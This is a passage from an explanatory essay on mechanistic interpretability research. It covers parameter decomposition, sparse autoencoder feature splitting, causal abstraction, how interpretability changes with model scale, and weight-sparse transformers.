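The third requirement is the hardest to enforce. Deleting all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once and checking that the output stays the same is not enough, because two of those pieces might have large effects that cancel. Deleting both would leave the output unchanged, even though deleting either one alone would change it.

A made-up explanation could also pass this test. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for each training example, designed to give the right output on that example, and adds one more piece so that the total equals the network's weights. The output on any training example then stays correct when every piece except its own is deleted. But these pieces are a table of answers and don't explain how the network works.

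The method instead requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is switched off, wholly or partly. It multiplies each piece by a mask:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The table of answers fails this test, because switching on the pieces for other examples spoils the output.

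There are too many combinations of masks to try them all. An earlier version of the method, from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), chose r at random and correctly recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. But random masks can miss serious faults. Suppose that, of 1,000 supposedly unimportant pieces, half raise the output by 0.01 each and half lower it by 0.01 each. With random masks, these effects largely cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.09. Keeping every piece that raises the output and deleting every piece that lowers it moves the output by 5.

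When Bushnaq and colleagues trained on language models with only random masks, they found masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing. They therefore added an adversary that adjusts r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible, while training adjusts the pieces and their importances to withstand it.

A decomposition can't be expected to resist the adversary completely. A network that uses superposition always has some interference from features it is not using, and an adversary with enough freedom could add up this harmless noise, as in the example. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they require the adversary to use the same values of r on many texts at once, to direct it towards systematic faults. They acknowledge that they don't know exactly how much resistance is enough.

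### A language model in 9,972 pieces

They tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which they had trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back, which hold more than half of the model's weights. After training, only 9,972 pieces were still in use, and on average about 205 mattered for any one token. That is an average of fewer than nine per matrix, although each matrix could have as many as 768 independent pieces.

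Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one piece responds to the word "it", another to newlines, and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages on which a piece mattered and one on which it did not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. After they excluded cases where a piece had very low importance, the model did about as well with the pieces as with ordinary transcoder features.

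The method also works on attention, which the transcoders had left unexplained. At each token, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, from each earlier token. The better the two match, the more information the head copies from that earlier token. Because the method splits the matrices that produce queries and keys into pieces, it can split each match into contributions from pairs of query and key pieces. One pair can act in several heads.

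In the second layer, for example, one query piece and one key piece together make the model attend to the most recent tokens. Deleting the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, which suggests that the computation is spread over several heads. A researcher who studied heads separately might have missed this and called one of them the "previous token head" because it attends mainly to the previous token.

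Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mostly when the model can match the verb with an earlier "it" or "there", as in "there is". The detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

The adversary makes a large difference when researchers explain a particular prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives the token "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction and, without an adversary, found a set of six. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun.

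With only these six pieces switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the adversary chose which of the other pieces to switch on as well, the probability fell below 0.0005. The full model also has to suppress other possible words, and the six-piece explanation leaves out how it does this.

With the adversary, the search kept 150 pieces. The adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443, so even this larger set was incomplete. For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 pieces, 95 of which were also among the 150, at the same positions. Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the earlier work on finding small circuits probably has the same problem as the six-piece explanation. They did not try to explain all 150 pieces. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that connects them.

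### Editing the model by hand

If the pieces are real parts, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in the third layer that matters when the model processes the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the piece's writing direction to make the model predict "o" next, which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, though it also affected predictions elsewhere.

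Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with a standard method that trains a small addition to the same weight matrix. When trained on only ten examples, the standard method disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say they chose a task that suited their own method. The edit is still a stronger test of their explanation than labelling the piece, because they used what they thought the piece did to predict the edit's effect.

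### How much of the training the pieces recover

Bushnaq and colleagues measure how well the pieces together reproduce the original model using a score called pretraining compute recovered. A score of 10 per cent means that the decomposed model predicts only as well as the original did after using a tenth of its pretraining compute.

Here the loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. All the decomposed versions leave out the remainder.

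| Pieces used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces masked at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With the masks, the decomposition therefore recovers 8 to 27 per cent. The only earlier figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10 per cent, for the sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of GPT-4, a far larger model.

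The score falls steeply because models learn most quickly at the start of training. A model that guessed at random among the 50,277 possible tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The original model's loss is 8.1 lower than that, and the loss of 3.02 is 7.8 lower. By this measure, the decomposition captures 96 per cent of what the model learned, although it recovers only 8 per cent of the training. The lower figure is a better guide to what is missing, because the abilities a model acquires late in training are probably the subtler ones that people most want to understand.

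The adversary causes much larger failures when it has more time. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions moved from the original's using the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Random guessing would score about 8, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces completely destroy the model's predictions. Some of this may be the harmless interference that an adversary can always exploit, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could withstand much more.

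### Evidence that the parts exist

About 2 per cent of the rank-one pieces in use are enough to roughly reproduce the small model's predictions on a given token, and different tokens need different pieces. A network that used all its weights for every token could not be simplified this way. Together with the attention experiments and the emoticon edit, this is good evidence that the model has some separable parts. Finding a sum of rank-one pieces is not itself evidence of parts, because any matrix can be written as such a sum.

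These experiments are weaker evidence that the model consists entirely of such parts. The explanation leaves out most of what the model learned in the later part of its training, and the failures under longer searches show that some pieces matter in cases where the method labels them unimportant. Much of the remainder could be a tangled computation, or a better method might find more parts in it. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

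The network that selects which pieces matter is itself unexplained. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A person who understood all 9,972 pieces would still need this network to select which 205 to consider for a given token. The adversary's test reduces this problem because it checks the choice of pieces without relying on how the network made it.

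Bushnaq and colleagues also state that their method presupposes modularity, meaning that a network has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. They take it for granted that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. This condition is weaker than Simon's, since the parts may interact strongly. It is also partly testable, because without this kind of modularity the method would either need nearly all the pieces on every token or fail to reproduce the output.

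However, the test can't detect parts that are always used together. Under the LessWrong post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter acknowledges that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. The pieces that direct attention to recent tokens are close to this case, since the query piece matters on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key piece on 99.8 per cent.

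## Whether a network has one correct set of parts

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition produce different lists of a network's parts. Some methods may be better at finding the real parts, or there may be no single set of real parts, and each list may depend on the method's rules. Researchers can test this by changing a method slightly while keeping the network the same. If the parts belong to the network, the list should hardly change.

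### Six features or nine

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives an example in which the list of parts depends on the method used to find them. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with six features, one direction for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. A sparse autoencoder with six entries can learn these features and describe a blue square with two entries, "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with nine entries can instead learn every combination of colour and shape, and describe the same picture with the single entry "blue square".

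Training pushes the autoencoder towards the nine combinations, even though this network represents colour and shape separately. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The activations for a blue square are then the sum of two directions and have length √2. With six entries, the autoencoder activates two of them at 1 each, which adds 2λ to its loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty on active entries. With nine, it activates one at √2, which adds only 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the nine-entry version has the lower loss. With a third property that has three values, such as size, there would be nine features and 27 combinations.

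This helps explain feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary (an autoencoder's list of directions) corresponds to several narrower entries in a larger one. For example, researchers found an entry for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three entries, for letters, digits and encoded text. Training can reduce the penalty by using the larger dictionary's extra entries for common combinations. In the extreme case, the dictionary would have one entry for every training example. Smith compares this to Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system.

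Later layers can help decide between six features, one for each color and shape, and nine, one for each combination. If a later neuron responds to anything blue, the six-feature description gives it one connection, from "blue". The nine-feature description gives it three, one from each blue shape, and their equal strength looks like a coincidence. But if the neuron responds only to blue squares, it makes sense to treat "blue square" as a single feature.

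### Looking for units that cannot be divided

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units cannot be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. An added entry that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there.

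In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 entries had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete, but it would also be incomplete if it were a short extract from a longer list.

Evidence that dictionary entries can be broken down further is a bigger problem for the idea of one true list. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder to rewrite the directions in a 49,152-entry dictionary as combinations of 2,304 more basic ones. The entry for Albert Einstein split into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of an entry's basic directions and asked it to pick the matching entry from five descriptions. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

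The basic directions also resembled the entries of smaller dictionaries, as expected from the coloured shapes. However, they explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the larger dictionary's directions, so the Einstein entry may contain something that is not in the basic directions that make it up. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

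### Training twice on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each had a dictionary of 32,768 entries and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They paired the entries of one dictionary with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 46 degrees of its partner's. Only 42 per cent of entries were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

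The differences between runs rule out the simplest version of the idea that each run samples from one true list of features, in which every feature is equally likely to appear. If every feature had a 42 per cent chance of appearing in each run, only 0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3 per cent of one run's features would be absent from eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, and about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one. A true list could still exist if it contained a great many features that were each unlikely to appear in any given run.

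Some of the unshared entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone who checks a single dictionary for danger could therefore miss a dangerous feature that another run would have listed.

The overlap also depended on the method. It rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for autoencoders with the older penalty on active entries than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of entries were shared. But the network clearly determines part of the list, because even a 42 per cent overlap is far above chance. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost never come within 46 degrees of each other.

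Parameter decomposition may be less prone to splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with transcoders, which they expected because their method requires that any combination of unimportant pieces can be switched off without changing the output. In the coloured-shapes example, a piece of the weights that reads the direction "blue square" also responds, half as strongly, to a red square. An autoencoder can silence this response with a threshold, but a rank-one piece has no threshold. Given a red square, the pieces for blue squares, green squares, red circles and red triangles would all respond along with the piece for red squares, and switching them on or off would change the output. All five would therefore count as important, compared with two if the pieces were "red" and "square".

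Bushnaq and colleagues say that pieces meeting all their requirements are strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, if one accepts that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

### 45,543 ways to explain seven neurons

Another approach is to take a network small enough to search exhaustively and count the explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network that computed XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

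They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations and the labels of the neurons before it. The average circuit had 536 consistent labellings, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two known algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that behaved like those gates. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

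One neuron can have several labels because a label discards information. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x + y), where x and y are input bits. Its activation is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we treat any activation above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we raise the threshold to 1.5. The neurons that receive its output sometimes rule out one reading because they respond to a difference that the label ignores, but here they often left several readings possible.

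These totals overstate the disagreement, since two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one redundant neuron. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to four. But the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. A language model has vastly more tasks and neurons, and we can't tell from experiments this small which effect would be larger.

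### Swapping values between two runs

The search for neurons that behave like particular gates relied on causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory and illustrates it with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

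To test whether a network does this, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, in which the second pair matches.
3. In the algorithm, copy the value of "second pair matches" from the source run into the base run. Both pairs now count as matching, so the algorithm's answer becomes "true".
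4. In the network, copy the activations that supposedly hold this value, and check whether its answer also becomes "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The test is demanding because it checks an intermediate step as well as the output. But the researcher has to specify which activations hold the value, and these are rarely a neat group of neurons. Usually a computer searches for a map that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, so that one group of coordinates can stand for the value.

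A map from a system to an algorithm can supply a step that the system lacks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a system that computes "first pair matches" and the final answer, but never "second pair matches". The second pair matches exactly when the other two values agree, so a map can define the missing value by comparing them. Swapping this invented value changes the stored answer just as the algorithm predicts. Philosophers similarly argued decades ago that a loose enough mapping would let almost any physical object count as running almost any program. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under intervention doesn't establish where in the network each value is.

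### When any algorithm fits any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if there are no limits on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. A sufficiently powerful map can then identify the input from the activations, do the algorithm's computation itself, and produce new activations that lead to the required answer.

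They also showed that a computer can find such maps in practice. In one test, the model had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps, even though they can't do the task.

Two results suggest ways to limit this problem. The maps failed on sentences with names they had not been trained on, so testing on new kinds of input can detect them. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations of the activations, the match more closely followed the model's real ability during training. But there is good evidence that networks represent some things in ways that rotations can't capture, and nobody has a principled rule for how much more flexibility to allow.

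Rotations and other linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. The model also has a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Suppose the gender neuron g is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the number direction n is −1 for singular. A linear map can replace g and n with the coordinates g + n and g − n. For "the man", g + n is −4, and for "the woman" it is 2. Copying the 2 into the run on "the man", while leaving g − n at −2, gives g = 0 and n = 2. This makes the verb plural, as if the subject's gender controlled it.

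An ordinary run would reveal this particular error, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But the same paper reports that a standard search with linear maps found misleading features of this kind in real models, in a grammar task and in two-digit addition. An explanation that claims to describe the network's steps must therefore pass the swap test, but passing is not enough to show that the explanation is correct.

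### Features that recur, and two ways to add

Separately trained networks sometimes have the same parts, which suggests that the parts are not only products of the method used to find them. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different designs. These detectors are single neurons, so no fitted dictionary or map could have created the resemblance. Individual neurons match less often across language models. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had close counterparts across the models. Superposition would explain part of this, since the models could share features but spread them over different neurons.

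Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, so 7 + 8 = 3. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this. It represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. With 12 hours, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. Their sum, 450 degrees, is the same as 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. The network gets the coordinates of the sum by multiplying the coordinates of the two points, as in

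cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the clock and described another, which they called the pizza. A network using the pizza finds the midpoint between the two points. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies at 225 degrees, and doubling this gives 450 degrees again. The method works poorly when the points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. Its distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|, which is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but only 0.26 for 7 and 12. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

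Networks trained in similar ways can learn different parts. Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those forced to attend equally to both numbers learned the pizza algorithm. Some networks combined several algorithms.

But a researcher can test which of the two explanations fits a given network. On each circle, only the pizza gives a weaker signal when the two numbers are far apart. At a coarser level, the same description fits both, since each puts numbers on circles and combines their angles.

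### One set, several sets or the interpreter's choice

Some researchers hope to find one true set of parts in a network. On this view, feature splitting and disagreement between seeds are faults in today's methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that such a set exists. Philosophers call an explanation mechanistic if it shows how organised parts and their activities produce something, and biologists have such explanations at many levels. For example, a neuron's firing can be a single step in an account of a brain circuit, but it can also be explained at a lower level by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more real than the other, and which one is more useful depends on what someone wants to explain or change.

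This removes part of the problem. One dictionary can have a single entry for dogs and another an entry for each breed, and both can be right, just as an anatomist and a cell biologist can both be right about a heart. The dictionaries of different sizes that Leask and colleagues compared differ partly in this way. Disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds is harder to explain this way, because those dictionaries had the same size and purpose.

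Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses. In a stronger form of this view, the interpreter chooses the parts. The proof about unrestricted maps gives this stronger view little support, because the maps it allows can perform the algorithm themselves, and the maps in the experiment failed on unfamiliar names. An interpreter who has to predict how the network behaves on new inputs and under new interventions has much less choice of parts.

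The evidence best fits the view that a network has several correct sets of parts, each suited to a different purpose, though the network itself limits which sets are correct. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and an understanding of causes. By that standard, the clock algorithm is a wrong description of a network that uses the pizza algorithm, whatever the purpose. The case for one true set would be stronger if methods with different rules, such as autoencoders and parameter decomposition, consistently found the same parts of the same model at the same level of detail.

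## Whether the parts stay simple as models grow

A larger network could be harder to explain because it has more parts, each as easy to understand as before, or because the parts themselves are harder to understand. Only harder parts threaten component-level explanation in principle. A network with twice as many detectors for ordinary objects takes about twice as long to study, but if a part responds to something that no person can grasp, extra time and people don't help.

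More parts can still make an explanation require too much work, especially since the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. Doubling the parts from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the number of possible pairs from about 50 million to about 200 million.

The numbers are far higher in large language models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens of text. Looking at each entry for ten seconds would take about five years without a break. Even these entries left out a lot: when the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its pretraining compute. They also found scaling laws relating reconstruction error to the autoencoder's size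 and the number of entries active at once, so developers can forecast how well a larger one would do. But these laws don't show whether the entries for a more capable model are harder to understand.

### Olah's conjectured curve

Olah has conjectured that models become easier and harder to understand by turns as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in 2019 after long discussions with Olah. The curve has four stretches:

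1. Very simple models are easy to understand. In linear regression, for example, each input has a single coefficient that a person can read.
2. Somewhat more capable models are confusing. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes.
3. As models approach human performance, they have room for the right concepts and become clearer. Olah found InceptionV1 easier to understand than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier.
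4. Beyond human performance, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

Researchers should be able to tell muddled concepts from alien ones. A part that holds a muddled concept should respond to a jumble of things, and a more capable model should have cleaner parts in its place. A part that holds an alien concept should respond consistently, but in a way that is hard to put into words. Olah expected alien concepts to be very useful once learned, but to take more and more effort to learn.

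The conjecture allows for very many parts. Olah thought a full explanation of a network might be as long as the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that people could still understand it. Hubinger suspected the final decline would affect only people working without help, and that someone assisted by AI systems might avoid it.

The horizontal axis is capability, which is not the same as size, and the conjecture doesn't specify how to measure ease of understanding. Researchers who have tried to test it have mostly measured how well people or AI models can predict when a single part will respond.

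### Tests with people and image classifiers

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine image classifiers with more than 1,900 people. The smallest and oldest classifier was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it strongly.

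Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. With photographs as the examples, people scored about 80 per cent on all nine models, even though the models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. No model was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and training on 400 million images instead of one million made little difference. Scores fell sharply when the two new images produced less extreme activations, so 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the neurons.

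These results count against the rise in Olah's third stretch, at least for single neurons. But the nine models did not include AlexNet, so the study didn't test the comparison Olah had in mind. The test would also miss clearer features in a larger network if each feature were spread over several neurons.

Participants in the test could score above chance without help from the strongly activating examples, because they could use the barely activating images to rule out a wrong answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about a neuron. Participants should have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60 per cent on ResNet-50 and 54 per cent on ViT-B/32. The original scores were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and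 80 per cent for ViT-B/32, so ViT-B/32 beat its new baseline by 26 points and ResNet-50 by 23.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test in which participants could not rule out a wrong answer, and applied it to features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Participants studied examples of what activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to activate in a new image. A score of 50 is chance level.

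| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 |

The larger of the two models trained on labelled photographs scored higher, which is consistent with Olah's third stretch, but one pair can't establish a trend. The last four models are close to ViT-B in size and serve a much wider range of purposes, yet all scored lower. Across the six models, scores didn't correlate with performance on any benchmark Colin and colleagues examined. Features were easier to understand when they responded to a small, well-defined area of the image. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, although it came last in the clicking test, so their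 confidence was a poor guide.

Larger models don't reliably have better end-to-end explanations either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent improvement with size across eleven models and three datasets, using five methods that explain an answer by locating the important parts of an image.

### Asking GPT-4 to explain neurons

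Language models have too many neurons for people to test one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the task. They gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model given only this explanation then predicted the neuron's activations on other text. They usually scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

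OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, but most scored poorly. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary in *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues found that scores rose slowly when a more capable model wrote the explanations and fell sharply when the model being explained was larger.

This could mean that the parts of larger models are harder to understand, or only that neurons are the wrong parts. Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain. The directions they found had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. A layer with few explainable neurons can therefore still contain explainable directions. But they chose these directions for their scores, so the model may not use them.

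A good score is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the GPT-2 explanations more strictly, checking whether each neuron responded to every mention of the stated concept and to nothing else. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons showed that they had little or no causal role in how the model handled the stated concepts.

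### Neurons that recur in separate models

More recent measurements on larger language models suggest that an average over all neurons hides two opposite trends. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models with about 100 million to 30 billion weights. They ran the same 10 million tokens of text through two models of similar size from different families and compared the activations of each neuron in one model with those of each neuron in the other. They called two neurons shared, or Rosetta neurons, if each was the other's closest match.

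The number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N according to a power law:

R = c × N^α

Here c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The largest models had about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest. With α = 0.6, they would have about ten times as many shared neurons, but the fraction of neurons that are shared would be only about a fifth as large. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

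The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the remaining neurons stayed unselective at every size. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by checking whether a neuron's output favoured a small set of tokens. In vision models, they used an AI model to check whether the images that most activated each neuron had a single visual property in common. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size for shared neurons and fell for the others.

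Shared neurons in larger models were more often specialists in areas such as code and mathematics. One neuron in a model with 6.9 billion weights responded to the programming language JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used it alone to pick out JavaScript functions from functions in several languages, and it scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above random selection.

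They explain the two trends as a result of limited space. Suppose features have a ranking in which the r-th most useful has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and let s measure how cleanly a single neuron represents a feature. Making s larger helps the network less and less, and the total of s over all features can't exceed a budget proportional to N. The best allocation is then

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

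for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for all the others, which remain in superposition. The cut-off grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If β is 2, four times as many neurons allow about twice as many features to have a fairly clean neuron, and make the most important feature about four times as clean.

For the most useful features, this resembles Olah's third stretch, but a long tail of less useful ones stays mixed together at every model size. These may still be simple features that an autoencoder could separate. The study measured single neurons, so it can't show whether the features themselves become harder to understand.

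### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network so that its parts are easy to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many parts of the network.

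The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the model stayed fixed at its average activation. Circuits in ordinary models had about 16 times as many connections as those in sparse models with the same overall performance. Deleting a sparse model's circuit and leaving the rest intact severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

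The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could inspect them all.

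A second circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. The averaging suggests that a long list could make the circuit fail. To use made-up numbers, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. With a threshold of 0.1, the model would predict only one closing bracket for the longer list.

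When Gao and colleagues tried long lists, the full model made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible label. The shared mistake also suggests that the sparse circuit resembles something in ordinary models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, far more than in ordinary ones.

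The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed model size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, because those weights can go in more places. But Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

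Even at this size, not all the parts are simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other jobs. The researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because these looked simple, and each still took about a day of work.

Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones. They suggest training readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same patterns in larger systems. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, using small networks to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged.

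### A layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs, has a constraint with much less overhead. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a layer of named concepts to the model. The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These models first predict properties that people have chosen, such as "has wheels", and then compute their answers from those properties.

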